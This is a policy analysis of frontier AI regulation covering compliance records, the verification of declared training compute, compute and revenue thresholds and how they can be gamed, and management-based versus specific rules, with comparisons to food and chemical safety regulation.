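| Evaluation register | Confidential Model Report with detailed results | Public transparency report with summaries | Readers and amount of detail |
| Framework | Full copy to the AI Office | Public document | A broken public promise can bring a state penalty |
| Internal-use assessments | Part of the wider risk assessment | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | The states cover fewer risks |
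| Incident file | Report to the AI Office | Reports to state agencies | Definitions and deadlines |

A developer can write one public report for all three states. New York and Illinois both accept a system card that contains the required information. Illinois also requires a large developer's summaries to be machine-readable, meaning that software can extract the facts from them, but the Act doesn't prescribe a format. A company whose register already stores results as structured data could publish selected fields with the system card.

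Developers can also use one schedule for the quarterly summaries. It is simplest to follow New York's dates everywhere, as in the table of deadlines above.

The public report and the EU Model Report have to remain separate documents because the Model Report may contain material the company should not publish, such as successful attack prompts, details of the model's design and samples of dangerous answers. It is best to write the full confidential account first and prepare the public summary from it. A company that starts with the public summary might announce a conclusion that its detailed evidence does not support.

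The summary must still be fair. If the company published the score of 4 out of 40 but left out the score of 22, readers would badly underestimate what B could do. That summary could be a misleading statement under all three state laws, and the company's own register would be evidence against the company.

A company that keeps one set of records must still comply with state law, even if it complies with EU law. New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead. New York's option covers only incident reporting, and the company would have to send the state copies of its federal reports. Illinois' option can cover the whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. A company that chose either option and then broke the federal rule would also violate state law. Companies can't use either option yet because there is no binding federal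 rule for the states to designate.

### Tools for tests and compliance checks

Much of the system can run on ordinary business software, such as version control, access logs and databases. Developers can also run evaluations with free software such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, which logs the model's answers and tool use. Such software makes a test easier to repeat, but staff still have to choose a suitable test and elicit the model's abilities properly.

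Standards for reporting evaluations are less settled. STREAM, a standard researchers proposed in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge the results. None of the laws discussed here makes STREAM mandatory, so for now a company has to design its own register. It should record more than any one form requires.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes automating much more of the work. In its design, an "Inspector" checks an AI system against the law and identifies any breach. A "Mechanic" then tries to fix the breach, for example by filtering data or retraining a model, and the Inspector checks again. The Inspector could use a language model, fixed rules or a set of evaluations.

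The paper is a research plan that describes how such software should behave and specifies a data set for measuring its performance. It doesn't present a finished checker with a measured accuracy. Marino and Lane worry most that a checker will pass a system that breaks the law, because nobody would then fix the system. They also want the checker to verify information from outside suppliers, but say that doing this without direct access to the data is an open problem.

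A checker that judged each of 60 requirements correctly 95% of the time would still make three mistakes on average. If its errors were independent, it would get everything right only about one time in twenty. Before relying on the checker, a company would need to know which requirements it tended to misjudge.

Simple checks are more promising today. Software can find a missing reviewer, a late filing or a released model whose hash matches no completed test. Judging whether elicitation was good enough or a safety margin wide enough is much harder to automate. The Mechanic is also a poor fit for frontier models, because retraining a model to fix a problem would add to its training compute and might make earlier evaluations out of date.

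### Checking the compute a developer declares

A regulator that receives a figure of 2 × 10^26 has no easy way to confirm it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's rules and the revoked American order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Ansari reviews 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of chips. These six bear most directly on a compute ledger:

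| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer rented and for how long | Usable now | Omit the developer's own chips and other suppliers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job was training | Usable now with cooperative customers | 95% accurate in tests, but not tested against deliberate disguise |
| Site inspection | Whether the machines match the declaration | Usable now | Takes much labour and can't run continuously |
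| Counters on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research | Existing counters are for debugging and do not resist tampering |
| Secure areas on the chip | That a particular program ran | Needs research | Do not yet work across many chips at once |
| Proof of training | That the declared training produced the model | Needs research | Protocols are at an early stage |

Billing records are the most practical starting point for checking declared compute. Suppose B's developer rented 64,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, they could have performed about 5 × 10^26 operations. The declared 2 × 10^26 implies that they averaged 40% of peak speed, which is plausible. If the developer had declared 8 × 10^25 to stay below the state threshold, the implied figure would be 16%. That wouldn't prove the declaration false, since the chips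 might have stood idle or done other work, but the auditor could ask how they were used.

The check works only if the auditor sees all the bills. A developer could train partly on its own machines or split the work between suppliers. Inspections and electricity records can help find computers not covered by those bills, although electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling.

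Counters on the chips would measure operations more directly. NVIDIA's H100 already has some, but Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips had it. A developer planning for 2027 can't depend on secure counters.

In proof of training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. A checker then repeats selected stretches of training and compares the results with the saved copies. Repeating 1% of B's training would take 2 × 10^24 operations and cost about $1.4 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The checker would also need access to the data and a computer that both sides trusted.

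Most interest in these methods comes from people designing international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include cryptographic proof of training, three would rerun declared work, and five would require reports of compute use. A state attorney general or an Illinois auditor needs something simpler. A developer can help by keeping its invoices, job logs and some saved copies of the weights, which would also allow a stronger check later.

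### What compliance costs

The available cost estimates are a poor guide for a frontier developer. Marino and Lane cite a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. They also cite a 2024 estimate by Koh and colleagues of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates concern AI systems, such as a product for screening job applicants, rather than frontier models, and the 2021 estimate was made three years before the EU adopted the Act.

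The estimates differ too widely to show much about model B's costs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computation for its final training run would cost about $140 million. Seventeen per cent of that is about $24 million, while €400,000 is roughly 0.3%. Marino and Lane use the estimates to argue for automation, so they have some reason to stress high costs, but they did not produce the figures.

OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly requires 20% extra computation, which could cost far more than filling in forms. But OpenAI added it after the Hugging Face intrusion. Much of the expense therefore came from controlling dangerous models and would probably have arisen without any new law.

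A useful estimate for the company in the example would separate the cost of tests and security it would pay for anyway, the cost of the extra technical work the EU requires, and the cost of the state fees, filings and audits that depend on its revenue. Only the last cost would fall if its revenue were $400 million. More companies will soon have to make this calculation, since Crowell & Moring report projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

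## Compute, capability or company size as the test of who is covered

A threshold of 10^26 operations, meant to single out a few of the most advanced models, will no longer do so if more than 200 models pass it by 2030. It may also miss some advanced models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less training compute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Governor Newsom set up after his veto, explains that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold splits developers into two groups. Lawmakers therefore have to compromise between what they care about and what they can measure.

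### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler want compute used only as an initial filter. They argue that a crude measure is good enough when crossing the threshold triggers light duties that the law can later lift, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, but that burdensome or permanent duties need a measure that tracks risk more closely.

Two other papers support this division. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that registering a harmless model does very little damage, but a rule against deploying certain models would require carefully weighing its benefits and drawbacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

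Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute works even as a filter. She argues that its relationship with risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for lawmakers to know where to put the threshold. She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of text processed as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train.

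The objection that training compute poorly predicts a model's skills is hard to answer. Researchers often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models, and the loss they predict is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous skill will appear. Writing code has improved fairly predictably with scale, but many other skills have not.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give the threshold, which is to act as a filter. For a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to avoid a law also gets a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually. The dispute is therefore about whether the filter still catches the most capable models each year. If it also catches some harmless ones, the drawback is small.

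### What GPT-5 did to the filter

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known test of whether compute should determine who is covered. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5. Each previous GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. If OpenAI had kept to that pattern, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead concentrated on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

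CSIS's list of models above 10^26 operations includes GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. If the list is right, a law like California's would have required a transparency report for the older model but not for its more capable successor. The EU's lower threshold probably covers both.

This supports Hooker's objection to the American figure, but the compute figures are outside estimates, and the change of direction may be temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned how to scale up post-training productively.

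Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which suggests that compute still matters. The thresholds leave out most of that compute because they count only what went into the finished model.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which criticizes model-based rules, argues that thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Reasoning models have had extensive reinforcement learning and work through a problem before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, governments could follow progress by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a larger run would produce. Regulators lose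 these advantages as developers turn to other methods.

### How fast a fixed number loses its meaning

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. The yearly gain is uncertain, and Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that tried to measure it. Suppose it is threefold. The time *t*, in years, until ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 is then:

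3^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 by early February 2028. This tenfold fall would take 3.3 years if the compute needed halved each year, and 1.4 years if it fell to a fifth each year.

The cost would fall faster than the compute needed, because chips get cheaper too. The price of an operation halves in roughly the same 2.1 years, so a developer in 2028 would pay about $3.5 million for capability that cost $70 million in 2026 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Its model could match one that California's law covered in 2026 with a tenth of the compute that triggers the law.

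Distillation can shorten the delay further, because the EU's count for a small model leaves out the compute used to train the large model it was distilled from. The Commission could still act if it noticed the model. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act also allows the Commission to classify a model using benchmarks and other indicators.

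According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier abilities are likely to be widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. No plausible adjustment to a compute threshold would keep up with that. A threshold can still identify the models in which a new danger is likely to appear first, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare before smaller models catch up.

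### Computation at the time of use

A model can also gain ability after training. It can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. This takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, which the thresholds in the EU, the American states and Korea don't count.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can reach the same ability with roughly 100 times less training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per task than is normally efficient. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more compute per task can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations but that a developer might reach with 10^24 by using much more compute when running the model.

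Using much more computation per answer is expensive for everyday use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 1,000 times the computation costs $10, and one that uses a million times as much costs $10,000. No company would spend that on routine customer questions, but an attacker looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software might consider $10,000 cheap. The extra computation therefore matters most for rare and valuable tasks, some of which are dangerous.

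*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include the computation used to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take this computation into account when they apply the thresholds. Neither change would be easy to put into law. A developer doesn't know before training how much computation its customers will use on each task, and if it publishes the weights, it never finds out. The total across all customers would be unsuitable anyway, because it measures how popular a model is.

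A regulator could instead set the threshold lower to leave room for such gains. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements made after pre-training. They cite estimates that existing improvements of this kind can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute, so a tenfold margin would be too small for the largest known gains and far too small for the trade described above.

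Evaluations can measure the capability a model gains from computation during use if testers allow enough time and money. The EU Code's rules on elicitation seem to encourage this, but they help only with models that are already covered.

### Gaps in the definitions and how to repair them

Pistillo and Villalobos look for techniques that preserve or increase a model's capability while keeping its counted compute below a threshold. In one of their examples, a developer has a model just under the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, but the developer can stay below it by fine-tuning the old model if the law doesn't count fine-tuning compute.

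The paper proposes a different fix for each of four techniques. It was written before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, so some of its targets have since changed.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair | Treatment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Performance rises by about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original | The EU and the three states count all fine-tuning by the same developer |
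| Reusing a model to teach another | Saves up to a factor of 10 | Adjust the count for the saving | The EU leaves out the teacher's training but counts private synthetic data |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | Saves 20–76% | Adjust the count for the saving | The EU counts the compute behind the original weights, without an adjustment |
| Extra computation in use | 100 to 1,000 times more replaces about 100 times the training | Take it into account | Not counted |

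The 15% rule proposed for the 2023 American order would have created a small gap. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with 1.2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 13% of the original compute.

Heim and Koessler went further and recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. They also feared that developers would have to recalculate the total, and perhaps repeat their evaluations, for every fine-tuned version. That advice is now out of date. Developers have since shifted much more of their effort to the stages after pre-training, so the EU and the states made the better choice by counting all stages.

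The proposed adjustments for savings are harder to apply than a plain count of compute. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a model that it built by enlarging another, this is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP if the technique saves 20%, and 3.3 × 10^25 if it saves 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A simpler fix would require developers to tell the regulator when they use one of these techniques on a model near the threshold, so that officials can decide whether to look more closely.

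Hooker found another gap in thresholds for particular fields. The 2023 order's lower limit applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the total. The limit could also be too strict, since one protein model exceeded it sixfold but did not appear to pose a markedly different risk from earlier models.

### Raising, lowering or indexing the threshold

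Before updating a compute threshold, a regulator must decide whether the threshold should mark a fixed level of capability or cover only the leading models. Marking a fixed level of capability requires lowering the threshold as training methods improve, while covering only the leading models requires raising it as developers train larger ones.

Within a few years, these aims require very different thresholds. This comparison again assumes a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and also that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report since 2010. After 2.1 years, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 10^24 to mark the same ability. To keep its place relative to the largest models, it would have to rise to about 1.8 × 10^26, more than 180 times as high as 10^24.

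*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours raising the threshold over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise a threshold and reasons to lower it. Experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may become better at defending itself, and either would justify raising it. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason, because they bring smaller companies above the threshold but don't make a model trained with a given amount of compute any safer.

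The Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The AI Act gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons to do so. Algorithmic improvements favour a lower threshold. The case for hardware efficiency is ambiguous, as Heim and Koessler note, because more efficient hardware changes who can afford a training run but not what the run produces. However, the Act's comparison with the most advanced models suggests that the threshold should rise as the frontier advances.

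Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari, who notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. That number is harder to defend than regular review. On CSIS's figures from May 2026, it would cover three models instead of about eighteen. It would match the American threshold, but if the estimates for GPT-5 are right, it would also bring into EU law the gap that GPT-5 exposed there.

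Ansari still listed the EU threshold as 10^25 in September 2026, and it does not appear to have changed since. California's threshold also appears unchanged. Its first annual review is not due until 2027 and, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, SB 53 requires only a reassessment, so the Legislature would still have to pass any change.

A rule that updates automatically would avoid waiting for officials to revise it. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Hooker would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so changes as incomes do.

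Either rule would leave a developer unsure whether it was covered, because that would depend on what its rivals did that year. A regulator could solve this by calculating the threshold from the previous year's models and publishing it each January. The regulator would still need reliable figures from developers. A ranking would also always select some models, even in a year when none was dangerous.

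### Judging the alternatives on the same criteria

A good trigger should track risk, be known before training, and be hard to game and easy to check. None of the available measures does well on all four.

| Trigger | Known before training | Hard to game | Cheap to check | Tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly | Fairly | Loosely |
| Capability tests | No | No | No | Best of these |
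| Compute adjusted for efficiency | No | Depends on the performance measure | No | Depends on the performance measure |
| Company revenue | Yes, from the previous year | Fairly, if affiliates count | Yes | Poorly |
| AI research spending | Yes, from past years and budgets | Depends on accounting rules | Fairly | Loosely |
| Number of users | No | Fairly | Fairly | Measures reach more than danger |

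Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but their scores are unreliable, as OpenAI's cyber evaluations showed. A company can also choose easy tests, and proving that a model lacks an ability is especially hard.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier AI by its dangerous capabilities and to update the definition over time. Brundage and colleagues already use a changing definition, which covers general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. A developer can't be sure before training whether its model will meet such a definition. A law could reduce the uncertainty by presuming that a company's next model will qualify if its last one did.

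Lawmakers have tried to combine compute and ability in a single number. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Under the threefold assumption, a model trained in 2026 with a little over 10^25 operations would have met that test. The test would have kept the threshold tied to one level of ability without new legislation, but the final bill dropped it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against such measures for now because researchers don't agree on how to calculate them and checking them could expose a company's trade secrets.

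Revenue is the easiest measure to check, since companies already keep accounts. Its main use is to decide which AI developers can afford heavier duties. It would not work as the only test, because it would cover large companies that do not develop AI, such as supermarket chains. It also misses a well-funded laboratory that has built a powerful model but sells nothing.

Research spending is a better test of who should be covered than training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but its spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of its computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A spending test like the one in the FRONTIER Act would therefore have kept covering OpenAI however it divided its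 computing between experiments and final training runs. It would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's while spending little.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives a practical reason for doing so. Researchers are working on models that keep learning after release, so their weights would change constantly. It could then become unclear what counts as one model, let alone how much compute went into it.

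A company-based law would also fit dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, where the failures involved OpenAI's network, monitoring and staff decisions. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company for a similar reason.

The American state laws are already partly company-based, since they cover developers but require transparency reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under a fully company-based law, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on GPT-5 as well. Such a law would need a sensible limit on which models require reports, or the company would have to write a full report on every small translation model it released.

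A law that regulates companies instead of models still needs a threshold to identify which companies it covers, but errors in that threshold are less damaging. A large developer is likely to stay above a spending limit for years, whereas individual models can fall on either side of a compute limit from one release to the next.

But such a law would not cover small developers at all. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, applies even more strongly here. The faster training costs fall, the more serious this gap will be.

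### Combining triggers with "and" or "or"

How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. California applies its heavier duties only to developers that pass both the compute threshold and the revenue test, and Korea attaches further conditions to its compute figure. Each additional requirement narrows the law's coverage. This protects small companies, but it also means that a developer that one trigger wrongly misses escapes the rule even if it meets the other conditions.

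Triggers joined by "or" widen coverage. In the EU, for example, designation can cover models that the compute threshold misses. Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers, to catch the most widely used ones.

A law could apply its lightest duties, such as registration and incident reporting, to any developer that passes either a compute threshold or a research-spending threshold. A company can know its compute and spending in advance, and would find it difficult to stay below both thresholds while building one of the most capable models. Evaluations could then determine which safeguards each model needs, as Heim and Koessler propose.

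That would still not cover the small company with the distilled model, which might have cost a few million dollars. To cover it, the regulator would need the power to designate individual models and staff who regularly test new ones, including those that nobody has reported.

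## Fixed tests, general duties and self-written plans

Besides defining which developers it covers, a law must specify what they have to do. A legislature worried about biological weapons could require developers to run a particular test, to keep the risk acceptable, or to write and follow a plan for managing the risk. The choice among these affects how easily a developer can comply without making its model safer, and how much officials need to know to detect this.

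A specific rule states exactly what a developer must do or what result it must reach, as China's pass marks do. A general duty sets an aim and lets the developer choose the method. A third kind of rule requires the developer to write its own plan and follow it, as SB 53 requires of large developers. Regulation scholars call this management-based regulation, because the law governs how a company manages a risk. In road law, a limit of 70 miles an hour is a specific rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a general duty. A management-based rule would require each haulage company to write a speed policy and follow it.

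### One duty written three ways

Suppose lawmakers want developers to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The duty could take any of these forms:

- Before release, the developer must put the 200 laboratory questions in the annex to the model, with its refusals switched off. If the model answers more than 80 correctly, the developer must add the listed safeguards.
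- The developer must keep the risk that its model helps anyone make a biological weapon at an acceptable level.
- The developer must write, publish and follow a plan that explains how it tests for such help, which results call for stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are.

| | Specific rule | General duty | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prove | It ran the test and scored 80 or less, or added the safeguards | The remaining risk is acceptable, if the law puts the burden on the developer | It has a plan on the required subjects and followed it |
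| How it could comply on paper only | Train the model on the 200 questions | Commission a reassuring report | Write a plan that asks little |
| When the test becomes outdated | Nothing changes until someone amends the annex | The developer must find a better test | The developer decides when to revise the plan |

Now suppose the model answers 70 questions correctly on its own and 130 when staff connect it to a database of research papers. Under the specific rule, the developer can release it without the safeguards, because the annex does not mention databases. Under the general duty, the developer would struggle to defend that decision if officials learned of the second result. Under its own plan, whether the developer can do so depends on whether it promised to test with such tools.

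The specific rule is harder to apply to biology because anyone can read the annex to a statute, and a list of the hardest steps in making a biological weapon might help an attacker. A regulator could keep the questions secret and run the test itself, but it would need its own biologists and access to unreleased models.

### When each form suits

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work they target. Technology-based rules require actions, such as running a named test. Performance-based rules require results, such as keeping pollution below a maximum level. Management-based rules target the planning stage, before the company acts. The specific rule above requires both an action and a result, and the general duty resembles a performance-based rule without a number.

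Officials' choice between these types of rules depends mainly on two conditions. If officials can cheaply measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, they should require a result and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, officials can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. If neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strongest, because companies know their own processes better than officials do.

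On this theory, a self-written plan suits testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Nobody can measure the harm from an attack that has not happened, and a model's score on laboratory questions is only a loose measure of the danger. The methods of building and testing frontier models also change within months, even though the models may resemble one another at any given time.

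The theory also assumes that officials understand the aim in general terms, can tell a good plan from a poor one, can check whether the company carries it out, and can punish a company that doesn't. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the conditions that make it hard to write a specific rule may also make it hard to say what good management is. An official who doesn't know which biology test is adequate will have trouble judging a company's choice of test.

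Only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could examine each plan in detail and even approve it in advance. Most fields with such rules lack this advantage. The American rule on chemical accidents, for example, covered more than 25,000 sites, too many for an agency to study closely. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States checked them afterwards, apparently because its agency had less money.

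### Why a company may prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decision in two steps. Planning costs *C*. After planning, the company learns *M*, its net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. *E(M)* is the gain it expects beforehand. Without any law, it plans if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero.

If planning seems worth its cost to a company and carrying out the plan would pay, no law is necessary. If planning doesn't seem worth its cost but carrying out the plan would pay, the law only has to require planning. Massachusetts took this approach when it required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably in part because buying less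 of a chemical saves money. If neither planning nor carrying out the plan pays, which is probably the most common case, the law must require both.

A duty to carry out plans can discourage a company from planning. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million. Before planning costs, its expected gain from planning is $100,000. If it also has a 10% chance of discovering a fault that the law would force it to fix for $2 million, that gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000. With planning costs of $50,000, the company loses $150,000 on average by planning. It will plan only if it expects the penalties for not planning to exceed that amount.

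The sums could be much larger for an AI developer. If thorough biology tests had a one in ten chance of delaying a release by a month, and that month were worth $50 million in sales, thorough testing would cost the company $5 million on average. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not be enough on its own to make the company test thoroughly, though it has other reasons to, including lawsuits, its reputation and its own wish to avoid a disaster. The company can also avoid the penalty altogether by writing a plan that requires only a quick test.

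### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat how specific the law on frontier AI should be as a matter of degree, to be decided separately for each requirement. A requirement can be more specific if people understand the risk well, know which behaviour reduces it and value legal certainty highly, and more general if companies' interests already match the public's.

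They conclude that the law should describe tests for dangerous abilities only in general terms for now, because there is no best practice yet and elicitation is especially difficult. But a law can already list the kinds of information a developer must report. The American state laws roughly follow this division, setting exact deadlines for incident reports but requiring no tests.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with general principles, have regulators and outside experts closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The rules should become more specific as good practice emerges. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, starting with detailed rules and becoming more principle-based from the 1990s. The detailed rules had proved burdensome and did not prevent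 the Three Mile Island accident. However, nuclear regulators started with more expertise than industry, because the military had developed the technology.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
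- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Most of these assumptions still seem reasonable in late 2026. OpenAI was still working out what its Critical level required when a model reached it, so a legislature could hardly have listed the safeguards in advance. The fourth assumption doesn't clearly favour either form, as the paper accepts, because a company that puts profit first may interpret a principle too loosely but may also exploit gaps in a rule.

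California adopted the flexible wording without the close supervision that was meant to accompany it. In July 2025, lawmakers amended SB 53 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed the requirement, according to CSIS. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The EU is closer to the recommended approach, because the AI Office receives companies' plans and can question them and test their models.

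The paper lists management-based regulation as one of several names for a principle-based approach, but notes that some scholars see real differences. The difference matters here because if a developer's plan contains a number, the duty to follow the plan works like a specific rule that applies to one company.

### What happened in food and chemicals

The best-known management-based rules concern food. In 1997 and 1998, the United States began to apply a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points to meat, poultry and fish. Each company lists what could go wrong at every stage of production, identifies the points where it can control those hazards, and sets a limit at each point. It then checks that it stays within the limits, corrects any breach and keeps records. Similar rules for chemical sites followed the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

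Coglianese and Lazer collected the results then available. All of them compare figures over time without controlling for other causes.

| Field | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in American meat and poultry | Down about 10 to 60% from the earlier level, depending on the product | Regulators also introduced limits on Salmonella |
| Illness in the United States from seven food-borne bacteria | Down 23% from 1996 to 2001 | Food can also become unsafe in kitchens and restaurants |
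| Damage claims in the chemical industry | Down 40% from 1987 to 1997 | The worker safety rule dates from 1992 and the public safety rule from 1996 |
| Use of toxic chemicals by Massachusetts companies | Down 41% from 1990 to 1999 | The state that ran the programme reported the result |

Massachusetts also reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions, more than the national average. But many other New England states without comparable programmes also beat the average. They are the closest thing to a control group in this evidence, and comparing Massachusetts with them makes the programme's effect look smaller.

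Compliance was poor even where results improved. Three years after the fish rule began, most processors' plans did not meet it. Inspectors visited each fish processor only once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen to inspect was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Officials examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the company had not fully analysed its hazards. These plants may not have been typical, but the findings suggest that many companies had planned badly.

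Perhaps even imperfect planning makes food safer, or perhaps the limits on Salmonella, or changes unrelated to the law, explain most of the improvement. We can't tell which from the figures. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, considered management-based strategies useful, but thought the results unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to make them the main approach to environmental protection.

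The evidence only weakly supports using plans for AI. Food inspectors can count Salmonella, so they can eventually tell whether food companies' plans work, but inadequate plans for biological risks from AI might go unnoticed until an attack. Food regulators also combined plans with measured limits. An AI law could do the same by requiring every developer to follow its own plan and pass a minimum biology test, which the regulator would keep secret and update. The test would catch the weakest plans, but developers would still have to look for dangers it missed.

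### Who updates the details

Someone would have to keep that minimum test up to date. Schuett and colleagues would give the task to whoever has the expertise and information, can make changes quickly and has interests close to the public's. Legislatures are usually the slowest. Standards bodies can also be slow if every member has to agree, and companies may dominate them.

A workable division for biology would be to require testing by statute and let an agency decide what counts as adequate. Outside experts could then write the detailed methods. The agency should be free to reject a method, since experts from industry might favour lenient ones. California's Department of Technology would need more power to fill the agency's role, since it can only recommend changes.

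### Safe harbours

A safe harbour treats a company that follows a recognised standard as having met its legal duty. The EU, for example, presumes that a company has met its duty if it follows a harmonised standard.

American food regulators used a weaker tool, non-binding guidance. A fish processor that followed the guidance would probably have an acceptable plan. A processor that chose another method had to show scientifically that the method worked just as well. Coglianese and Lazer warn, however, that companies may come to treat such guidance as binding.

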